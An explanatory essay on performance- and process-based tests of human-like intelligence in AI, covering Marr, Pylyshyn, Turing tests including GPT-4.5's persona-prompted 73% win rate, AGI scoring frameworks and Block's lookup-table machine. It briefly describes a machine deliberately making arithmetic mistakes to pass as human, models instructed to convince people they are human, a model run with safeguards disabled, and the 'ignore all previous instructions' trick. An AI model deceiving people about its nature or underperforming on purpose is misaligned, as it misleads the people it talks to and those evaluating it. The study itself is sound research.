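# Performance-based and process-based tests of human-like intelligence in AI

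## Two questions a test can ask

Researchers who compare artificial intelligence with human intelligence use two kinds of test. A performance-based test scores only a system's output. The tester may mark the answers against a key, compare the system's score with people's, or ask judges whether they think a person produced the answers. A process-based test scores whether the system produces its output the way people do, or at least in some way that would count as intelligent. Evidence about the process can come from behaviour, such as the errors a system makes, or from looking inside the system. The choice between the two kinds of test has divided philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. The choice matters more now that language models, the AI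 systems that generate text, do as well as people on many exams, because people who accept the scores still disagree about what they mean.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, express the difference as two equations. Their topic is theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, but the notation fits any task. Given the same input A, a person produces an output M through a computation f, and a machine produces an output M′ through a computation f′. A tester can ask whether M = M′, meaning that the person and the machine give the same output, or whether f = f′, meaning that they compute it in the same way.

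In mathematics, two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so M = M′ on all inputs would guarantee f = f′. Hu and colleagues use f more narrowly, to mean the procedure that carries out the mapping. Many different procedures can carry out the same mapping, and most of the dispute over the two kinds of test arises from this fact.

### Three ways to 391

A score on one multiplication problem can't distinguish between methods that give the same answer. Take 23 × 17 = 391. One system stores the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and looks this one up. A schoolchild uses long multiplication, adding 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 10 = 230 to get 391. A shopkeeper rounds both numbers to 20, gets 400, and subtracts a little by feel. The exact correction is 9, since 23 × 17 = (20 + 3)(20 − 3) = 400 − 9, so the shopkeeper sometimes gets 391 too.

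The methods become easier to tell apart with longer numbers. If a memory can fetch any entry in one step, looking up the product of two six-digit numbers takes about as long as looking up 23 × 17, although the table now needs 810 billion entries. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products plus additions, so 23 × 17 takes 4 products and a pair of six-digit numbers takes 36. Estimating from the leading digits takes roughly the same time however long the numbers are, but the error grows with the numbers. A tester who timed the answers could therefore identify the schoolchild, but could not tell the table from the shopkeeper.

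Different methods of multiplying 23 by 17 produce different errors. A child who forgets to carry the 2 from 3 × 7 = 21 writes 141 instead of 161 and ends with 371, exactly 20 short. Estimation produces near misses such as 390. Someone using a table may find an entry missing, or read the wrong row and answer 374, which is 22 × 17. The psychologist Michael Dawson makes the same point about a sealed calculator in LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*. Forgotten carries suggest that a person works column by column, while a person who pictures an abacus should make quite different mistakes. A process signature is a regularity that one way of solving a task predicts and another does not.

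However, people do not all use the same f. Menary (2015), in *Mathematical practices*, describes two written methods for getting 253 from 23 × 11. One adds 23 and 230, and the other adds 200, 30 and 23. Hu and colleagues also note that people sometimes use lookup tables, as most adults presumably do for 7 × 8. So a tester who wants to know whether f = f′ must first specify whose f they mean and on which problems.

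### What, how and in what material

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he used the example of a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information.

The top, computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level concerns the representation, or how the device represents numbers, and the algorithm, or the steps it performs on them. The register may use ordinary numerals, start with the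 rightmost digits and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical material. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm that the register's transistors carry out, and Marr mentions a working noughts-and-crosses machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

In the multiplication example, the table and the schoolchild match at the top level, at least for two-digit numbers, but differ at the middle level. The shopkeeper is harder to classify because estimation, strictly speaking, computes a different function. It gives the same answer as multiplication for some inputs but not others, and a test with few items could easily fail to reveal this.

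Marr expected behaviour to reveal the middle level, the algorithm, because different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. The chapter's example is a pair of programs that Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote, in 1976 and 1979, to recover depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Both programs rested on the same theory of what the task requires. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the 1976 algorithm, and gave the best evidence that it uses something roughly like the 1979 one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same scheme to AI. The top-level analysis starts from a model's training objective, systematic errors help to reveal the algorithm, and the study of artificial neurons and circuits covers the lower end.

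A second pair of terms comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, running on the same basic operations. The table and a person who carefully does long multiplication are weakly equivalent over two-digit numbers. The table and the shopkeeper both gave 391, but they are not weakly equivalent because their answers differ for some other inputs.

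The clause about basic operations makes strong equivalence a very strict standard. Suppose two people both write out 161 + 230, but one recalls 3 × 7 = 21 in a single step while the other counts up 7, 14, 21. Their written work is identical, but they are not strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, because a step that is basic for one is a calculation for the other.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) treats weak equivalence as agreement at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence as agreement at the algorithmic level. It says that Turing's test checks only for weak equivalence. It also calls Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, and proposes a coarser one.

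Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, argues that a tester who can observe only behaviour can still get beyond weak equivalence. Besides the answer a person gives, the tester can observe how the time to answer changes with the problem. If one process finishes in a fixed time whatever the input, and another takes longer as the input lengthens, they cannot be the same algorithm. The tester compares how the times grow rather than absolute speeds, because a chip and a child would run at different speeds even with the same algorithm. Pylyshyn treats a match in this growth as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. The table and the shopkeeper show why it is not sufficient, since both answer in a fixed time.

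### Human-level and human-like

Human-level intelligence and human-like intelligence are often confused. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) define human-level intelligence as thinking as well as people do, and human-like intelligence as thinking through processes comparable to people's. They call the two "logically independent", and arithmetic provides examples of each without the other.

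The table of 8,100 products is better than a human at two-digit multiplication because it makes no carrying errors, but its process is nothing like long multiplication. BUGGY, a computer model from the late 1970s, illustrates the opposite case. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton based it on the mistakes children make in subtraction. In the model, mistakes that had looked like random slips follow from detailed but faulty rules. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to 52 − 38, where the right answer is 14. A program that subtracts by such a rule performs well below the level of a competent adult, but its process is human-like if the model is right about the children. The model could be wrong because, as Pylyshyn points out, inferring rules from errors involves a longer chain of deduction than other methods do.

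"Human-like" is ambiguous because it can describe a system's outputs or the process that produces them. ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, had human-like outputs, and some users were hard to convince that it was a machine. It worked by fitting the user's sentences into templates. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) uses ELIZA to show that two systems can be weakly equivalent, meaning that their outputs match, even when their procedures are very different.

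The equation M = M′ compares the machine with a person, whereas many performance-based tests compare it with an answer key. Both comparisons give the same result when the person is right. But if the person drops the carry and writes 371 instead of the correct 391, a machine that answers 391 passes the test of correctness but doesn't match the person, while a machine that answers 371 matches the person but fails the test.

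### What a score measures

Whichever comparison a tester makes, the score has to bear on the ability the tester cares about. Psychologists call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. It defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The "construct" is the ability itself, which, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). The same paper describes two classic checks. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of unrelated abilities less closely (discriminant validity).

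Suppose the table scores 100 out of 100 on two-digit products. The score is excellent evidence that the system returns correct two-digit products, but poor evidence that it can multiply, since it will fail the first three-digit problem. Patching the table does not help. Hu and colleagues imagine a system that stores the right answer each time it fails, so that its score keeps climbing while its method never changes. They worry that something similar happens when a company updates a model on the items that exposed its weaknesses. Looking up a stored answer would then be a shortcut, a way of getting items right without the ability that the test is meant to measure. There can also be subtler gaps between score and ability. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a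 model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu take this objection much further. They argue that every benchmark score mixes capacity with exposure, because a system may pass or fail depending only on whether it has seen the material before. They consider this a structural fault of performance-based tests that better benchmarks could not fix. That seems too strong for arithmetic. There are more than 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a tester who draws fresh ones can be confident that the training data did not contain the answers. The objection is stronger for exam questions in law or medicine, where new questions resemble old ones and nobody outside the company that built the system can inspect the training data.

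A test can also be valid for one kind of test-taker but not another. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. Hu and colleagues describe an engineer who programs a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot passes, but this does not show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

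Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same tasks. Without a baseline, calling a model "human-level" is a guess. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tester then reports what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

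These details can change how a system compares with people. Adults with pencil and paper will mostly get 23 × 17 right, but the same adults with five seconds and no paper presumably will not, so one system could fall below the median adult in the first condition and above it in the second. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had, along with the statistical uncertainty in the human scores and any differences between the human test and the machine's. Hu and colleagues also warn against assuming that people would score perfectly, because human scores dropped too on some altered theory-of-mind puzzles that researchers had thought trivial for people. A process-based test also needs people's errors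 and times on each problem, because the percentage of correct answers doesn't show who forgot to carry a digit.

Every tester decides what to compare and what to conclude from a match. A tester can compare answers with a key, answers with people's answers, or the computations that produce the answers. Burnell and colleagues compare outputs and take a match to show what a system can accomplish, deliberately leaving open how it does so. Hu and colleagues want testers to compare computations, because nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody could list every multiplication problem. Both approaches are coherent. But a tester who knows only that a machine and a person both answered 391 needs further evidence to conclude that the machine multiplies as people do.

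## Tests of performance: imitation and scores against human norms

Many performance-based tests compare machines with people, either by imitation or by score. In an imitation test, judges look at answers or hold conversations and try to tell the machine from the person, and the machine does well when they can't. This kind of test needs no answer key, but a machine can fail it by being too good, because judges know that people make mistakes. In a norm-referenced test, people and the machine attempt the same tasks, and the tester reports where the machine's score falls among the human scores. A machine can get the top score on this kind of test even if it sounds nothing like a person.

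### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", it would have to be settled by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He valued the game for separating people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, since typed messages hide the players' looks and voices.

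Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no better than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He did not call this figure a pass mark.

One sample question in Turing's 1950 paper asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and a person who forgot to carry from the tens column to the hundreds would get the printed answer. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he says later that a machine could make mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy at arithmetic would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. So a machine that plays well may show a process signature, such as a slow answer with a dropped carry, without using the process that normally produces it.

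Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought the objection was strong but not troubling, because it matters only for machines that fail the game. On this view, success is good evidence of intelligence, though failure is little evidence against it.

### GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt

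In the version of the imitation game that most researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine each try to convince an interrogator that they are the human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each interrogator messaged both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes and then said which one was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

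The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a template-matching program from the 1960s. The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

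| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if the rate at which interrogators pick it as the human is not significantly below 50%. By this criterion alone, interrogators who guessed at random would pass every machine. ELIZA serves as a check on this, and interrogators rejected it in 77% of games, so they were not simply guessing.

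The prompt made a large difference. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 lost to the human witness in nearly two-thirds of games and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either population. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that developers could train the persona into the model instead. That seems right if the question is whether the system passes. But the experimenters supplied a good deal of knowledge about what strikes people as human through the persona prompt, and they say that the models could not easily infer which behaviours would seem human without being told. Turing's forecast requires the machine to win only 30% of the time, rather than 50%. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt met that threshold overall, though not against the undergraduates.

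Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and games of fifteen minutes instead of five. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Having nearly three times as many messages to judge from didn't help them. These experiments don't show whether experts, people playing for money or people with several hours would do better.

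Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made small talk (61% of games) or probed opinions, feelings and humour (50%). They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing had imagined questions about chess, poetry and sums. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Verdicts that cited a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity also tended to be right. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and how badly it fits their idea of an AI.

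Jones and Bergen nevertheless argue that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the machine must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This doesn't follow if interrogators decide largely on style, which was the reason they gave most often. Jones and Bergen nearly concede this when they suggest that human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

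GPT-4.5's 73% is also odd as a measure of indistinguishability. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have made interrogators right 73% of the time, so its conversations must have differed from people's in some way that interrogators responded to. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ too, and some would beat most others at seeming human. If so, GPT-4.5 resembles an unusually convincing person more than it resembles people in general.

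### Captions, colours and eye movements

Machines can imitate more than human conversation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. Its September 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results task by task.

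In most of the tests, a judge saw a single answer and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Half the answers came from people. The researchers scored each task by averaging the percentage of human answers and the percentage of machine answers that judges identified correctly. A judge who guesses scores 50% on average, and so does a judge who calls every answer human. The AI judges in the table are simple statistical classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled examples.

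| Task | Human answers called human | Machine answers called machine | Average for human judges | Average for trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Give one associated word | 58% | 47% | 53% | well above human judges |
| Hold a conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66%, from single sentences |
| Name an image's dominant colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | below human judges |
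| Name three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Look around an image | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

Human judges performed close to chance on all six tasks. Many of the systems were old by 2026 standards, but GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on every task, did at least as well as the others, with averages between 44% and 56%. Judges who worked in AI recognised machine answers more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones.

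The near-50% averages mean different things on different tasks. For the eye-movement task, the researchers recorded where people looked in an image and asked judges to tell these paths from computed ones. As a check, they laid the same path over different images, and judges again did no better than chance. People evidently can't read eye movements, so a machine that fools them on this task hasn't achieved much. Captions and conversations are fairer tests because people deal with them every day.

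Results varied most in tests of conversation. The 57% comes from judges who read finished exchanges on set topics such as films and sport. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo at the same time, the judges identified the machine every time. The model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, and the length and timing of its replies may also have given it away. The researchers then switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. In conversations of up to eight exchanges, 28 judges no longer identified the machine every time, although they did better as the conversations grew longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's total failure and GPT-4.5's 73% both come from three-party conversations with live questioning. These results depend on the model, its instructions and its safeguards, so saying that a machine passed "the Turing test" is too imprecise.

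Zhang and colleagues also compared imitation with accuracy. The captioning system GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP imitated humans better.

### Why judges fail

The chatbot Blenderbot was among the hardest systems for human judges to detect. When it talked to another AI, judges called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for speakers in conversations between two people. But the trained classifier detected Blenderbot more easily than any other conversational system, so the text contained evidence that the human judges missed.

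Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, built an experiment around two reasons a judge may fail to distinguish a machine from a person. The machine's answers may be so similar to people's that nobody could separate them, which they call a failure of encoding. Or the answers may differ in ways that the judge overlooks or misreads, which they call a failure of readout. An ordinary Turing test gives the same score in both cases, so it can't show which failure occurred.

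Researchers collected answers from people and from GPT models to the *Strange Stories*, short narratives about deception, irony and misunderstanding that psychologists use to test theory of mind. A judge read a story and two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and was asked to pick out either the person's answer or the model's. More than 3,800 people acted as judges, as did GPT-4 and GPT-5. To measure encoding, or whether the answers contained evidence of their source, the researchers trained a statistical model to guess the source from features such as length, typos, repetition and punctuation. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4's answers and 93% for GPT-5's, so nearly all the pairs contained enough evidence to identify the machine.

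People made less use of the differences between human and machine answers with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. The study measured their sensitivity, where 0 means that the judge can't tell the sources apart at all. Sensitivity fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5 when people had to find the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the person's. GPT-4's answers were long, and people had correctly treated length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were much closer to people's in length. The remaining clues were mostly typos and dense punctuation, and people gave them little weight.

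GPT-5 as a judge scored above 2 on both tasks. GPT-4 had done worse than people, and when it had to identify the human answer, it was wrong more often than right because it chose the longer answer. The reasons GPT-5 gave for its choices only partly matched the features that predicted them, and the match was closer for people.

The two outputs in this experiment clearly differ, so M does not equal M′. But punctuation has very little to do with understanding irony. A judge who identifies GPT-5 by its punctuation learns nothing about how well it understands the story, and a developer who trained it to make typos would improve its imitation without improving its understanding.

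AI judges do not always do this well. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers learned from labelled examples, and GPT-5 in the *Strange Stories* experiment always had a human answer to compare with the machine's. An AI judge without such help may be no better than a person.

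A machine passes an imitation test when particular judges, using a particular format and amount of time, do not reliably tell its output from people's. This doesn't show whether other judges could tell the difference, or how the machine produced its output. In an example from the philosopher Ned Block, a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation.

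### French's questions about associations

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a well-prepared interrogator could learn more than this, because some questions reveal how a mind came to be the way it is. Beneath conscious thought, people have a network of associations built up over a lifetime in a human body and culture. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure this effect for many word pairs in a sample of people, then test the two witnesses on the same pairs and compare their response times with the sample's. The human witness should roughly follow the sample's pattern, but a machine should not unless its associations have similar strengths.

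French also proposed questions that don't require measuring response times. An interrogator might ask a witness to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and then for a start-up computer company, or to rate jackets as blankets and banana splits as medicine. Few people have thought about these before, and answering draws on many faint associations at once. French held that no programmer could work out all these associations in advance, so a machine would need to have experienced the world much as people do to answer as they would.

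French meant this as a criticism of Turing. On an imaginary island where the only flying creatures are seagulls, the inhabitants might decide that a thing can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats would fail this test even though they fly. French argued that Turing's game similarly tests for human intelligence, not intelligence in general. The argument also blurs the line between performance-based and process-based tests. French's interrogator sees only typed answers and their timing but uses them as process signatures, so a test scored on whether judges take the machine for a person can provide evidence about process.

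The word-association task in the 72,191-test study comes closest to testing French's idea. Zhang and colleagues collected single-word responses to 1,500 prompts from 40 people and five AI models. Human judges averaged 53% accuracy, their lowest score on any of the six tasks. They recognised 58% of the responses from Word2Vec, an early method that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts, as machine-made, but only 41% of those from a version of GPT-3. Associations therefore appear to reveal less than French thought.

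However, French's interrogator has a survey of how people answer and judges a witness on a whole series of responses. The judges here saw one word at a time and had only their own intuition. Almost any common word is a possible human response to another, so a judge can learn very little from one word. The trained classifier is more like French's interrogator, since it had learned from many human and machine responses, and it did far better than the human judges. Part of its advantage was artificial, because detection was almost perfect when the classifier and a response came from the same underlying word representations. But classifiers also beat people on responses from systems that were not in the classifiers' training data. French seems to have been right that human and machine associations can be told apart, but too optimistic about how easily people would do it. The task did not include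 response times or ratings of strange pairings, so it leaves much of his proposal untested.

The idea that only human experience could produce human associations looks weaker than it did in 1990. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text by people who have had experiences such as wearing jackets and eating banana splits, and the text preserves many of their associations. In a 2012 article in *Science*, French suggested that vast records of human life might let machines answer such questions after all. If so, a machine whose associations differ from people's has probably not formed them as people do, but matching associations may come from its own experience or from reading about other people's.

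### Scores against a human norm

Turing's test stopped being a formal benchmark years ago, but it may still be influential. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge University research centre, describes "The next Turing tests", a policy article published in *Science* in August 2026. In the article, Umang Bhatt and co-authors argue that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they want to move away from asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person. Their objection to asking whether a system can match a person also applies to norm-referenced tests, which have become the main way of measuring progress towards AGI.

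*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on performance and generality. An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can earn a grade for a narrow task or for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Only the wide range counts towards AGI. The framework's first principle is to judge capabilities, not processes, so Morris and colleagues conclude that a system could reach AGI in their sense without thinking or understanding as people do.

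The word "skilled" matters in this scheme because a percentile is meaningful only if the tester specifies the comparison group. The 50th percentile of people who can already translate Finnish is far above the 50th percentile of all adults, most of whom can't translate a word of it.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as their standard and produce a single percentage. They borrow their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on which test scores rise and fall together. Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 points:

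| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The researchers subdivide each ability. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Only a total of 100% counts as AGI. The researchers chose equal weights to reward breadth, but this makes intermediate totals hard to interpret. A system with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90%, though it could learn nothing lasting from experience. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 more than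 doubled GPT-4's total score but made no progress on storing new memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose narrow tests because a system can sometimes complete a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks, and they want to know whether it has that ability. But their evidence that a test isolates an ability comes from people. Repeating a list of digits is a good test of a person's working memory because the person has to keep the list in mind. A language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so a perfect score doesn't necessarily show the same ability. The scheme needs measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing for people and machines, and the human research can't establish that by itself.

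Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty, because their Google DeepMind framework does not specify how a system must do a task. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine these: problem solving and social cognition. They propose secret test items, several task formats for each faculty and an independent check of the results. They also recommend recording speed throughout, but do not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

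The tester ends up with a profile of ten separate results, which Burnell and colleagues do not add together. Their example profiles are hypothetical, since good tests are still missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. One imaginary system beats the human median on all ten faculties, and they describe it as able to match at least half of the human sample. It beats half of the sample on each faculty, but not necessarily the same half. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but such a person would still be exceptional.

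They also recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the components and users never use the model on its own. They admit that, by this standard, connecting a model to a calculator makes it more intelligent, although a calculator doesn't make a person more intelligent. This seems harmless when the claim is about what a product can do, but it is more of a problem when the claim is about the model itself.

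A pass on a norm-referenced test is a claim about human-level performance. It means the system did at least as well as a stated proportion of a stated group of people, on the test's tasks and under its conditions.

### When people disagree with the key

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) checked how well benchmark answer keys represent people. They took 30 items from each of nine well-known benchmarks of common-sense and social reasoning and gave them to 117 people, who made 2,685 ratings. Participants rated each option on a slider from 0 to 100, rather than choosing one, and then reported how confident they were.

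On average, people agreed with the benchmark's official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for simple ethical questions (88%) and lowest for judging whether a remark is supportive (45%, below the 50% expected from guessing). In that task, the answer key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A model with a perfect score on this benchmark would far exceed the human score by answering quite differently from people. Ying and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks because they cover matters of judgement, such as morality and humour, so the 69.7% is not an estimate of agreement on benchmarks in general.

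Ying and colleagues argue that replacing the official label with the majority's answer would not be enough, because people often really disagree. Their best-known example is The Dress, a photograph in which some people see a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one, both with complete confidence. In the slider data, too, people sometimes confidently chose opposite ends of the scale. Others gave intermediate ratings with high confidence, which suggests that they thought the remark was moderately supportive rather than being undecided. Ying and colleagues therefore want testers to compare a model's whole distribution of answers with that of a human population.

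Suppose 60% of people rate a remark at 100 and 40% rate it at 0. A model that always answers 100 agrees perfectly with the majority label. Ying and colleagues suggest measures including the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the model's ratings would have to shift to reproduce the human ones. For this model, 40% of the ratings would have to move by 100 points, so the distance is 40. A model that answers 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest has a distance of zero.

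This comparison suits only some purposes. A theorem prover, for example, should not reproduce the distribution of human mistakes, and Ying and colleagues exclude such tasks. Testers also have to find out why people disagree. Answers can vary because a question poses a hard moral problem or because it is badly worded, and if the wording is the cause, a model that matches the variation shows nothing of interest.

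A model can differ from people even when the distance between its distribution of answers and theirs is zero. The model that switches between 100 and 0 matches the population, but a person who is sure that the remark is supportive would presumably say so again tomorrow. Ying and colleagues point out that one person's errors tend to be correlated, and they would prefer the population's distribution to emerge from many simulated individuals, each of whom is consistent. The outputs of such a model would be human-like in a much fuller sense than those of a model that matched an answer key, although they acknowledge that it might still reach its judgements through entirely non-human internal representations.

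## The lookup-table argument against purely behavioural tests

A machine could match the whole distribution of people's answers, including their mistakes, by looking up every answer. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses this possibility to argue that behaviour alone, however good, does not make a machine intelligent. Block worked out in full an idea that *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They remarked in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking".

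### The definition and the machine

Block wanted to refute the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could find, so he began by improving the obvious one, that intelligence is passing Turing's test. That definition counts a machine that passes by luck as intelligent and one that fails because of a blown fuse as unintelligent, so he requires a disposition to pass instead. Judges may also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a stupid one, as people did with Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. (His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.) Block therefore drops the judges and requires that the replies be sensible. He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without circularity, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can be done.

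Another repair replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid have the capacity but not the disposition. The final definition identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that some people have more of than others.

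Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. A typist can type only finitely many texts in an hour. In his thought experiment, a vast team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his imaginary Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds those that begin with A, B, C, and continues in this way until the hour is up. A more compact version stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each remark the interrogator could make at each point. Philosophers later nicknamed the machine Blockhead.

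The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Blockhead is possible.
2. Blockhead would have the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
3. Blockhead would not be intelligent.
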